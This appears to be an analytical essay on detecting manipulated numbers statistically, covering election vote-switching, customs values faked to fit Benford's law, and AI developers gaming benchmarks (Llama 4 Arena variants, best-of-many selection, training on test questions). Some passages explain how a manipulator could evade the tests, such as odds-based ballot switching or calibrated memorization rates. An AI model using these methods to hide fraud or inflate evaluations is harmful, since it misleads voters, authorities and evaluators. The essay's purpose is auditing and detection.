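A ballot can now count for A in two ways. It was for A from the start, with a probability of 48%, or it was against A and the manipulators switched it, with a probability of 0.52 × 0.15 = 7.8%. Each ballot therefore has a 55.8% chance of counting for A, independently of the others. In a precinct with n ballots, the probability that A gets exactly k of them is

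n! / (k!(n − k)!) × 0.558^k × 0.442^(n−k).

This is the binomial distribution, which A's count would also follow in an honest election with 55.8% support, so the total variation distance between the two elections is zero. Turnout is also unchanged, because every switched ballot replaces a real one. Digit tests, entropy and turnout charts will therefore flag the stolen election exactly as often as they would flag that honest election. This is a mathematical result, so no future test that uses only the published counts can do better.

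Using random numbers to switch ballots gives A's counts the same variation as in an honest election. If officials instead switched exactly 15% of the opposing ballots in each precinct, A's average would be the same, but the counts would vary too little. In precincts with 1,000 ballots, A's count would have a standard deviation of 13.4 votes, compared with 15.7 in an honest election at 55.8%.

An analyst who knew that every precinct had the same underlying support could test for this shortage of variation. With 100 precincts and a 5% false alarm rate, the test would detect the fixed rule about 69% of the time. But real precincts usually differ in support by many percentage points, which would hide a difference of two or three votes in a thousand.

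### The honest spread

Real differences between precincts also give rise to an objection. If A's honest support in a precinct is p, switching 15% of the opposing votes raises the expected share to

p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.85p.

The spread between precincts therefore shrinks by 15%. Two precincts with 20% and 80% support for A, 60 points apart, end up at 32% and 83%, 51 points apart. A's expected share is at least 15% in every precinct, even where almost nobody supports A.

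These traces help detect manipulation only if the analyst knows what the honest spread should be. An honest election in which A's support ranged from 32% to 83% would produce the same counts. The analyst can't tell from the counts alone whether the precincts were originally further apart or whether A's support was below 15% in opponents' strongholds.

A manipulator who expects such a comparison can choose a better rule, such as multiplying A's odds (votes for A divided by votes against) by about 1.37 in every precinct. This also turns 48% into 55.8%, but it changes few votes where A is very weak.

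| A's honest support | After switching 15% of opposing votes everywhere | After multiplying the odds by 1.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 32.0% | 25.5% |
| 48% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 80% | 83.0% | 84.5% |

With the second rule, the precincts at 20% and 80% end up 59 points apart, almost as far as before, and the artificial floor disappears. The manipulators would switch about 1% of opposing votes in A's weakest precinct and 23% in the strongest. To set these rates, they need an estimate of A's support in each precinct, which officials have once they have counted the ballots.

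The analyst can do better by using outside knowledge. Johnson predicted the Republican share of the two-party vote in US counties from 672 demographic variables and the results of the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections. For the 2020 election, the typical error was about 1.5 percentage points. To test the method, Johnson switched 70,000 votes from Republican to Democratic in the results for Wayne County, Michigan, which lowered the Republican share there by 8.1 points. The model's prediction differed from the altered result by 7.3 points, enough to clearly flag the county.

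Smaller frauds could still go undetected. In Georgia, where the margin was just under 12,000 votes, there were 19 counties where someone could have switched enough votes to reverse the state's result without being flagged, but Michigan had no such county.

The method also needs places that the manipulators didn't reach. In a separate analysis, Johnson fitted the model only to the states that had sued over the 2020 results in Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Georgia, and used it to predict the results in those four. This can answer a skeptic who trusts the results from the states that sued. If someone had switched 15% of Republican votes throughout the four states, the Republican share in an evenly divided county would have been about 7.5 points too low, nearly five times the typical error of 1.6 points.

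But Johnson acknowledges that similar fraud in the trusted states would bias the model toward missing it. If the ballot-switching rule affects every county, for example, each share changes from p to 0.15 + 0.85p. An ordinary linear regression adjusts to this perfectly, because its predictions change by the same formula. Its errors even shrink by 15%, so the manipulated election looks slightly more predictable than the honest one. Johnson's model also penalizes large coefficients, so it would adjust only approximately. An analyst might notice that the coefficients differ from those in earlier elections, but a genuine national swing could also change them.

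Fraud coordinated across neighboring counties can also be mistaken for a gap in the model. In Starr County, on the Texas border, Republicans won 47.5% of the two-party vote, although the model predicted 34.2%. Several nearby counties also voted far more Republican than predicted. Johnson reasons that tampering would probably be isolated, so a cluster suggests that the model lacks some local factor, such as a shift among Hispanic voters. That is probably correct for south Texas, but the same reasoning would lead analysts to dismiss fraud that covered a group of neighboring counties. Johnson designed the method for fraud in a few isolated counties, so its results are not good evidence against coordinated fraud across a region.

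### Plans that show and improvisation that doesn't

Some plans make fraud easier to detect. If regional leaders tell officials to deliver 75% or 80%, the figures form peaks at those values, as they did at whole-number percentages in Russia. An honest election almost never produces such peaks. The officials may not mind being detected, because they have little reason to hide fraud where nobody prosecutes it.

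However, round figures do not prove that there was a plan, because tired officials in different precincts can all round their counts without consulting one another. Deckert and colleagues quote an election official in Tatarstan who admitted that there had been fraud in Russia's 2000 presidential election but blamed some of it on exhaustion, saying the vote counters "were already dead tired so they did it in an expedient way".

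Uncoordinated fraud can also look regular. The randomness of many local schemes may improve the fit with Benford's law, and it can hide the shrinking spread. Suppose A's honest support averages 48%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between precincts. In one version of the fraud, every official switches 15% of opposing votes to A. In the other, each official independently picks a rate uniformly between 0% and 30%, much as in the simulations by Deckert and colleagues. Assume that the rates are unrelated to A's local support.

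| Election | A's average share | Standard deviation between precincts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 48.0% | 10.0 points |
| Everyone uses the same 15% rate | 55.8% | 8.5 points |
| Each official picks a rate | 55.8% | 9.7 points |

The improvised fraud is just as large, but differences between officials replace most of the lost variation. With 1,000 precincts and roughly bell-shaped support, an analyst who knew only that the honest spread was 10 points would easily notice a spread of 8.5 points, but a spread of 9.7 points could well be due to chance.

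In this example, the coordinated fraud is easier to find. Coordination is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for escaping a test. It lets planners choose what the figures will look like, but to use this well they need to know which patterns an honest election would produce and which of them the analyst will check.

### Customs values that imitate Benford's law

Customs fraud is a good example of manipulation that imitates only some of the patterns in honest data. Traders pay duty on the value they declare, so some have a reason to lie. When a trader makes many declarations covering many different goods, honest values often follow Benford's law. A dishonest trader who knows this can choose first digits that fit. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues, 2025) develops tests for this kind of fraud.

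Each value can be written with one digit before the decimal point, so that €4,730 becomes 4.73, with a first digit of 4 and a remainder of 0.73. In the model of the fraud, the trader draws the first digit from Benford's law and the remainder from some other distribution. The first digits then have exactly the right frequencies, so the total variation distance for first digits is zero. A first-digit test with a 1% false alarm rate should therefore catch about 1% of these traders, as it did in the simulations.

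The remainders can still give the trader away. Under Benford's law, the probability that a remainder is at most u is

the sum over d = 1 to 9 of log₁₀((d + u)/d).

About 54.7% of remainders should therefore be below 0.5. If the trader spreads the later digits evenly, only 50% will be. One of the new tests measures the largest gap between the observed distribution of remainders and the one this formula predicts.

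Another test rewrites the values with one digit before the decimal point, groups them by first digit, and adds up each group. If the values follow Benford's law, the nine totals should be about equal, because values with higher first digits are rarer but larger. Barabesi and colleagues measure how far the totals differ from their expected values and subtract the ordinary first-digit statistic, which leaves mostly information about the later digits. Their combined test uses whichever of the two tests gives stronger evidence, with a threshold that keeps the overall false alarm rate at 1%.

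The table shows the power of the combined test for four of the simulated sources of remainders. The lognormal and Weibull distributions are common models for positive quantities such as trade values.

| Source of the remainders | 200 values | 500 values | 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow lognormal distribution (shape 0.3) | 74.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Wider lognormal distribution (shape 0.6) | 3.2% | 7.9% | 18.4% |
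| Weibull distribution (shape 2.2) | 11.2% | 36.5% | 74.9% |
| Uniform distribution from 0 to 20 | 19.1% | 55.9% | 89.7% |

Across all the sources tested, the new test's power with 500 values ranged from 7.9% to 99.6%. An older test that uses the first two digits together ranged from 2.3% to 46.6%. The new test is a major improvement, but its success depends on the trader's mistakes. The wider lognormal distribution is hard to detect because its digits are close to Benford's law.

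A trader who combines the first digit of one Benford number with the remainder of another still makes a small error. In true Benford data, the first digit and the remainder have a correlation of about 0.056, and drawing them separately reduces it to zero. If the trader instead draws the whole number from Benford's law, the correlation is preserved and the test's power falls to its false alarm rate.

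Barabesi and colleagues also applied the tests to two real traders whom customs investigators considered suspicious. Operator A had 290 distinct values, and their first digits fitted Benford's law well (p ≈ 0.6). But the new tests all gave p-values below 0.01, and the test based on the nine totals gave one below 0.0001. Operator B had 2,298 distinct values. Their first digits also fitted well (p = 0.58), but the combined test gave a p-value of 0.004.

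The result for Operator B is harder to interpret. As a rule of thumb, Barabesi and colleagues expect Benford's law to hold when the number of different goods is at least a fifth of the number of transactions. For this trader, the ratio was about a twentieth. The first digits still fitted the law well, which they find puzzling. But if Benford's law was never a good model for this trader's honest values, a departure in the later digits is weak evidence of fraud.

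The study says that in both cases legitimate business reasons could affect the digits, and that it cannot identify manipulation "with certainty". It recommends the tests for choosing which traders deserve closer checks, and leaves it to the authorities to establish whether fraud took place. The study doesn't report the outcome of any investigation, so its power figures come only from simulations.

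The tests would be difficult to use on elections. Precinct counts often don't follow Benford's law, and many have only two or three digits. When Barabesi and colleagues cut honest simulated values to two digits, the uncorrected combined test flagged almost all the samples. With three digits, the false alarm rate was 1.6%. They provide a correction for shortened values, but it cannot recover the information in the missing digits.

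A trader who reads the paper by Barabesi and colleagues could avoid its tests by generating complete Benford numbers. They think legal and administrative constraints may make this difficult, since a trader can't declare just any value for a shipment. A central election office that invents precinct results also faces constraints, but if the votes only have to add up and fit the register, a computer can easily produce results that do.

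## Whether gamed AI scores resemble manipulated vote counts

An AI developer is in much the same position as a central election office. One organization trains the model, often runs the tests and chooses which scores to publish, so it doesn't need thousands of local officials to follow a plan. The reasons to doubt that an outsider could catch gaming from the published scores fit into a short argument:

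1. A distributional test works only if honest and manipulated numbers are distributed differently.
2. Gaming usually acts before scoring, so the published number is a real test result.
3. Developers publish few numbers, and nobody knows what honest ones should look like.
4. Audits of reported scores will therefore miss most gaming.

The first premise follows almost directly from the total variation limit on a test's power. But honest and manipulated numbers can also differ in how the suspicious score compares with others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* compares three versions of a small language model that differed only in how much of their final training data came from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against a rival from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the leaderboard's users. Its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test,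 fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. An analyst who saw both results might suspect that the developer had trained for one test, but a developer who just wanted a better chat assistant could produce the same pattern.

The conclusion does not follow from the second premise without the third, because a real test result can still look strange. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a 500-question benchmark and has also memorized a random 30% of the answers. It will get 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 72% right on average. If all the questions are equally hard, its number of right answers has exactly the same distribution as it would for a model that had memorized nothing and had a 72% success rate. The same thing happened in the example where someone switched 15% of ballots at random. The score is wrong only because it is too high for this model, and an analyst can't see that without knowing what the model would have scored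 without the memorized answers.

### Llama 4

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena. The downloadable version was a different model. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labeled its entry "Experimental" and that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customized versions. But readers were not told that the score did not apply to the downloadable model.

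According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, users noticed because the model behaved very differently on the leaderboard than elsewhere. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that the leaderboard's maintainers apologized, changed their policies and scored the ordinary version, which ranked below older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Meta said at the time that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimized for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of its generative AI division, also denied a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained the models on test sets. According to Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, Al-Dahle called this "simply not true" and attributed the uneven quality users saw to implementations that still needed work.

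In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* and *The Benchmark Trap* report the same admission, but all three rely on that one interview, so they count as a single piece of evidence.

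LeCun's statement is credible because he was a senior insider speaking against Meta's interest. However, his knowledge may be secondhand, because The Decoder reports that he had recently claimed almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama. His quoted remarks also don't identify the benchmarks. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta itself later admitted using specialized, unreleased versions to raise scores in particular areas. The best-documented case is still the Arena score, which *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a survey of the models, treats as a marketing claim separate from the benchmark tables in Meta's technical documentation.

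LeCun's statement does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a developer can pick a different model for each test without training any of them on the answers. The statement also does not show that Meta invented a number. The score of 1417 was a real result for a version that Meta had described, briefly, as experimental. Reporting that score was therefore gaming rather than misreporting, although a table that presented several models' results as those of one model would be misreporting. In either case, people could not have found the problem from the numbers alone. They found it by using the model and reading the announcement closely.

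### The best of many tries

Meta had also tested many versions before the release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta and 10 to Google. To count them, the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves. The answers can name the wrong developer, so the counts are approximate. Analysts could not have made even a rough count from the leaderboard's public data, because the platform removes private comparisons before releasing it.

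Choosing the best of several results raises the score even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten such variants, and their measured scores follow a normal distribution. Let φ(x) be the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) the probability that one score falls below x, where x is in standard deviations from the mean. The average position of the highest of the ten scores is

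the integral of x × 10 × Φ(x)⁹ × φ(x) over all x, or about 1.54.

The best of ten therefore lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. In Arena points, the standard deviation is about 347/√n for a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents, or 6.3 points with 3,000 votes. For scale, a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of its comparisons.

If the variants differ in quality, their scores vary more and the gain is larger. The last column of the table assumes that their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, which brings the total standard deviation to √(6.3² + 20²), or about 21.

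| Variants tested | Best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Average gain if all are identical | Average gain if they really differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 32 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 12 points | 39 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 47 points |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. These figures require standard deviations between variants of about 65 and about 27 points, so they cannot describe the same simulation. The second figure is better to use because the paper's technical appendix repeats it.

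Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation's variance was "arbitrarily chosen" and had nothing to do with real scores. In its own analysis, Arena found that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of about 11 points, which would disappear as new votes came in. This is close to the 14 points in the table for 50 identical variants, so the two sides mainly disagree about how much real variants differ.

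The experiments on the live leaderboard do not settle this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, which is harder to explain by chance, but one pair is weak evidence of the typical spread.

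Arena is also right that new votes erode gains from luck but not gains from real differences between versions. With ten variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 29 of the 32 points gained would come from choosing a version that voters prefer. Arena considers this a benefit of private testing because it helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the developer releases the winning version and its rivals can test as many versions. Meta did not release the winning version of Llama 4, and the two sides dispute whether rivals had equal access to testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that only a few favored companies knew about private testing, while Arena says any developer could use it. Arena adds that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where several of the paper's researchers work, which is more than it tested for OpenAI or xAI.

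The practice LeCun described, using different models for different benchmarks, raises reported scores more than choosing the single best model does. Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants, and their scores on each of 12 benchmarks vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Releasing the variant with the best average raises the reported average by about 0.9 points, while reporting the best variant's score on each benchmark raises it by about 3.1 points. Each of those scores is real, and together they look like the results of a slightly better model, but no single variant produced them all.

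### Bribing a benchmark

A developer can also train a model on the test questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, analyze this as a form of election manipulation. They treat each model as a candidate and each dataset in a benchmark as a voter who ranks the candidates. Training a model on one dataset moves that model up in the voter's ranking and leaves the other models in the same order. Election theorists call this shift bribery, because a briber pays voters to move a favored candidate up.

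Gordienko and colleagues calculate how many datasets a developer must train on to put a given model at the top of a leaderboard. They assume that training on a dataset raises the model's score on it to 100% and changes no other score. If the leaderboard uses a plain average over m tasks, a model whose average is d below the leader's needs a total gain of m × d. The developer starts with the tasks where the model has the most room to improve and stops when the gains add up to that total.

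For example, suppose a model scores 46% on each of 24 tasks, and the leader averages 75%. To match the leader, the model needs 24 × 29 = 696 more percentage points in total. If training on a task raises its score to 100%, each one adds 54 points, so the developer must train on 13 tasks.

Some leaderboards instead rank models by mean win rate, which is the percentage of models that a model equals or beats on each task, averaged across tasks. A model in the middle of every ranking has a mean win rate of about 50%. If the leader's is 95%, the model needs 24 × 45 = 1,080 more points across the 24 tasks to catch up. It can gain only about 50 on each task, so the developer must now train on 22 of them. A perfect score counts for no more than a narrow win under this rule, so a few huge gains can't make up for mediocre results elsewhere.

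These invented examples match the typical results for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks on which Gordienko and colleagues had scores for 4,507 models. The median model would have to train on 13 of the tasks to rank first under a plain average and on 22 under mean win rate. On MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the medians were 16 and 44.5 subjects, respectively.

However, the developers with the most to gain from cheating may need to cheat much less than the medians suggest, because the median model on a list of 4,507 is not a serious contender. Under a plain average, 44 models (about 1%) could top the BIG-Bench Hard ranking by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with about 22 under mean win rate.

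Finding the smallest set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, since Gordienko and colleagues solved both real cases exactly with standard software.

These results measure how much a scoring rule would resist cheating, given a table of scores and a model to promote, but they cannot detect cheating. If a model tops the table, the calculation cannot show whether its developer trained on 22 tasks or none. Gordienko and colleagues say that they are not asking whether a benchmark is contaminated. They assume that cheating produces perfect scores, which would make it obvious, but a careful developer would stop well short of 100%. A rule that forces cheaters to train on more tasks could still help detection indirectly, because investigators would have more test data to look for in the training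 set.

### Invented scores and dishonest votes

A developer can also invent a score rather than manipulate what happens before scoring. This breaks the second premise completely, because no evaluation produced the number. The invented figure may be too round or even arithmetically impossible, which a distributional test could detect, as with clumsily invented vote counts.

Chatbot Arena's scores come from votes, so it is also open to a more literal kind of election fraud. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites research showing that users could identify the anonymous models and vote for the one they wanted to promote. Unusual voting patterns might expose these users, just as ballot stuffing can leave a trace in precinct results. Outsiders have trouble checking because the platform removes suspicious votes from the data it releases.

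The word "usually" in the second premise therefore matters, and nobody has measured how often developers invent scores. *The Benchmark Trap* says widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. The known cases came to light only through leaks, admissions or careless disclosure, so they are a poor guide to the rest.

Still, developers have a good reason to game a score rather than invent one. If a model is public, anyone can expose an invented score by repeating the test, but repeating it won't expose contamination. Inventing a score is safer when the model is unreleased or outsiders can't run the test.

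According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI funded the research group Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and the two kept their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This arrangement is not evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But if it had, the reported score would still have been a real test result, and nobody could have detected the training from the score alone.

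### Few numbers and no baseline

The third premise holds for a typical model report but not for every source of scores. The BIG-Bench Hard data that Gordienko and colleagues used contain more than 100,000 scores, enough to study how results on one task usually relate to results on another. An analyst could then look for models that do unexpectedly well on a few tasks.

But the baseline would come from the same leaderboard, so if many developers had trained on the test questions, their models' scores would help define what looks normal. Johnson's model of US counties had the same weakness, because fraud in the trusted states would have made similar fraud elsewhere harder to detect.

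More data can reveal selective reporting. Suppose a developer tests ten identical variants with 3,000 votes each and publishes the best score. If the leaderboard then calculates a separate score from 2,000 new votes, it will be about 10 points lower on average. For one model, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the drop only about 22% of the time, because both scores are noisy. If the developer did this with 20 models, a test of the average drop would detect it more than 99% of the time. Such a test can detect only lucky scores, since a variant that voters really prefer will keep its advantage.

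Results for individual questions are most useful for detecting contamination. Suppose a benchmark has 200 easy, 200 medium and 200 hard questions, and a model has memorized a random 30% of the answers. The last column shows a model with the same overall score that has memorized none of them, assuming that greater ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor at every level of difficulty.

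| Questions | Before memorizing | After memorizing 30% of the answers | Honest model with the same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| Medium | 50.0% | 65.0% | 84.2% |
| Hard | 2.0% | 31.4% | 9.8% |
| All | 49.0% | 64.3% | 64.3% |

The two models have the same overall score, but the contaminated model scores much lower than the honest one on medium questions and three times as high on hard ones. With 200 questions in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain these differences. Memorizing sets a minimum score on hard questions, just as switching 15% of all opposing ballots sets a minimum share for a candidate in hostile precincts.

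The analyst needs other models' results to know which questions are hard, and must assume that roughly the same questions are hard for uncontaminated models. A model with unusual training might solve difficult geometry problems and fail easy history questions without being contaminated. A flag would therefore be a reason to check the training data, but it would not prove contamination.

The conclusion that audits will miss most gaming is therefore convincing when developers publish one average per benchmark, but less so when they publish their model's answer to every question, at least for accidental contamination, which nobody has disguised. A developer who cheats deliberately could still imitate the honest model in the table by having its own model memorize about 80% of the easy answers it would otherwise miss, 68% of the medium ones and 8% of the hard ones. To choose those rates, the developer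 would need to know how hard each question is for other models, which public question-by-question results would reveal to cheaters and auditors alike.

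## Statistical checks on reported benchmark scores

Nobody seems to have published a Benford test of AI benchmark scores, although an auditor could easily run one, since digit tests need only a list of numbers. The closest work is *Can We Mathematically Spot Possible Manipulation of Results in Research Manuscripts* (2023), which compares the leading digits of results in economics papers with Benford's law. There are good reasons not to apply this test to AI scores, but the arithmetic of percentages allows a different and sometimes much stronger check.

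### Why Benford's law does not fit

Benford's law is a poor fit for benchmark scores, because an accuracy can't exceed 100% and the scores on any one benchmark rarely cover a factor of ten. The law predicts that 30% of scores begin with 1. Developers of leading models often report scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Guessing gets about 25%, so few models score between 10% and 20%. Epoch AI measured 13% to 15% for three older models, but they lost points because they did not write their answers in the required format.

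Benford's law fits scores near the top of the scale even less well. It expects only 4.6% of numbers to begin with 9, but by September 2026 the three leading models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page had scores between 94.70% and 95.45%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out, so a score's first digit mostly reflects how good the models were at the time.

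A Benford's law test can also give different results for accuracy and error rate, even though the two contain the same information. A model that gets 95.45% of the questions right gets 4.55% wrong, so the first digit is 9 or 4 depending on which figure is reported. Data that follow Benford's law still follow it after a change of units, but generally not after subtraction from 100. Pooling scores from many benchmarks would widen the range, but the digits would then depend on which benchmarks the analyst included and how hard they were.

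The last-digit test fails for another reason. It relies on all ten last digits being equally likely, but on one run of GPQA Diamond, every possible score between 85% and 95% ends in 4 or 9 when rounded to one decimal place. An honest list of such scores would therefore look very suspicious under this test.

### Is the score possible?

The granularity check tests whether a reported percentage is arithmetically possible given the number of test items. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 questions from a larger set of 448. It includes only those that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong.

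A single run can produce from 0 to 198 right answers. That gives 199 possible scores, 0.505 percentage points apart. There are 1,001 one-decimal values from 0.0 to 100.0, so only about a fifth of them can be the result of one run. If a developer averages n runs, the possible scores are

100 × k / (198 × n), for k = 0 to 198 × n.

More runs make the steps smaller until every one-decimal value is possible.

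| Runs averaged | Step between possible scores | Share of one-decimal values that are possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 points | 20% |
| 2 | 0.253 points | 40% |
| 4 | 0.126 points | 79% |
| 5 | 0.101 points | 99% |
| 6 or more | 0.084 points or less | 100% |

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its R1 model scored 71.5% on 198 GPQA questions. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company generated 64 answers to each question and averaged the results. That makes 12,672 graded answers, and any total from 9,055 to 9,066 right answers rounds to 71.5%. A single run cannot give that score, because 141 right answers give 71.2% and 142 give 71.7%, so an auditor who assumed a single run would accuse DeepSeek unfairly.

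The check raises no false alarms if the auditor knows the number of questions, the number of runs and the rounding rule, but the auditor may have one of these wrong. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that, because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Solving 300 of 477 would give 62.9%. An auditor who assumed one run of 500 problems would call that score impossible, since such a run can only produce multiples of 0.2%.

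Extra decimals make the check much more powerful. With two decimals, only 2% of values are possible for one run of GPQA Diamond, and all of them become possible only when a score averages at least 51 runs. The three leading scores on Vals AI's page are 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. They correspond to 189, 188.5 and 187.5 right answers out of 198, as expected if Vals AI averaged two runs. Developers can make their scores easier to check by publishing a second decimal, which takes no extra work.

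A granularity check catches an invented one-decimal score about 80% of the time if the developer attributes it to a single run, but never if the developer claims it is an average of six runs. Granularity checks are good at finding typing errors and carelessly invented scores, but they miss any false score that matches a whole number of correct answers. For example, a developer whose model got 160 questions right can report 170, or 85.9%, and pass.

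### Scores that have to fit together

The check is stronger when a developer reports several scores from the same test, because the scores all depend on the same counts. *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) describes free software that applies this idea to machine learning papers. Much of the software deals with binary classification, where a program sorts cases into two groups, such as diseased and healthy.

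Suppose a test set has 100 diseased patients and 1,000 healthy ones. A paper reports that its program correctly classified 81.0% of the diseased patients and 85.0% of the healthy ones, with an overall accuracy of 85.0%. Each figure is possible by itself, but the first two mean 81 and 850 right answers, so the overall accuracy must be 931 out of 1,100, or 84.6%. The three figures can't all come from the test the paper describes.

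The software automates this reasoning for 20 common performance scores. For each possible number of right answers in one group, it calculates which numbers in the other group would fit each reported score, allowing for rounding. If no pair of counts fits all the scores, the results are inconsistent. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, stress that this is a numerical test, not a statistical one, so chance can't cause a false alarm. A flag means that either the scores or the assumed setup must be wrong, but it doesn't show which.

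Averages are harder to check, as with GPQA Diamond. Researchers often divide their data into several parts, test on each part in turn and average the scores. Five parts of about 20 cases each allow more than ten billion combinations of counts. The software avoids trying them all by using integer programming, a standard method for finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of constraints. This works for only four of the scores, including accuracy, because the others aren't simple sums of the counts. If a paper also reports the best and worst result among the parts, the test can rule out more combinations.

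An earlier form of the method had its largest success in research on programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Kovács and Fazekas analyzed more than 100 papers and found that a flaw in measuring performance had distorted the ranking of algorithms in almost all of them. The visible retina is a circle inside a dark rectangle, and some papers included the dark corners, which contain no vessels, when they calculated accuracy. If the corners make up 30% of the image and a program labels them all correctly but is 94% accurate inside the circle, including them raises its accuracy to 95.8%. Readers therefore could not fairly compare the figures in different papers, even when the papers used the same images.

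This could have happened without anyone cheating, and the check can't establish whether anyone did. It is useful because it revealed a problem across a whole field from the published numbers alone, which the digit tests have never convincingly done for elections.

In another case, arithmetic checks detected a problem close to contamination. Eleven papers reported overly optimistic results for predicting premature birth from electrical signals in the uterus. Other researchers rebuilt all 11 methods and traced the results to artificial cases, which the papers had added to balance the data in a way that leaked information from the test cases into training. Fazekas and Kovács showed that the software can detect the same mistake from the reported scores, presumably because the extra cases change the totals. They also found that some highly cited studies of skin lesions reported scores that could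 not have come from the tests the studies described.

Contamination of a language model normally leaves no such trace, since the benchmark still has the same number of questions. Model reports also tend to give only one accuracy per benchmark, so there is little to cross-check. The method would be more useful if developers published a score for each subject along with the total. For example, if a benchmark has 100 biology questions and 100 physics questions, a model that gets 80% in biology and 90% in physics must have 85% overall, so a reported total of 86% would be inconsistent with the subject scores.

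### Running the test again

A score can pass every arithmetic check and still be false. The direct way to find out is to run the benchmark again. Epoch AI did this for eight models from different developers, choosing the best model from each that it had tested on GPQA Diamond. It compared its own result with the published one by calculating

z = (reported score − Epoch's score) / standard error.

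A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a significant difference at the 5% level.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Standard error | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
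| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

None of the differences is significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. Only Gemini's 86.4 is a possible score for a single run of all 198 questions. This is not suspicious either, because if all eight scores were averages over many runs, one or two would match a single-run value by chance.

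The comparison often misses small exaggerations. A reported score passes unless it differs from Epoch's by more than 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points for Grok 4 and 6 for DeepSeek R1. If the standard error is 2.7 points, a developer who added 5 points to a model's true score would be caught about 46% of the time.

Pooling the eight results makes the test somewhat more sensitive. The reported scores are 0.7 points higher on average, with a combined z of about 0.7, which is well within the range of chance. The data are also compatible with an average exaggeration of up to about 2.5 points. Mistral's score isn't really self-reported, because the company had published no GPQA result and Epoch used an outside evaluator's figure that the company endorsed. Without Mistral, the average gap rises to 1.1 points and z to about 1.1, which is still not significant.

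The standard errors also seem too large for this purpose. Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. For a model with GPT-5's score, chance variation between runs would then produce a standard error of at most 0.64 points, not 2.2. The rest almost certainly reflects uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. This uncertainty matters for judging the model's ability, but it largely cancels out when the auditor is only checking whether the developer reported its result correctly, because the developer and Epoch used the same 198 questions.

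With the smaller error, the test could detect much smaller gaps. If Meta had also averaged 16 runs, Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 2.8 points would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.02 or lower. Fewer runs would mean more noise, so the result depends on how many Meta actually used. The granularity check implies at least four, if Meta counted every question and rounded normally, because no average of one, two or three full runs rounds to 69.8.

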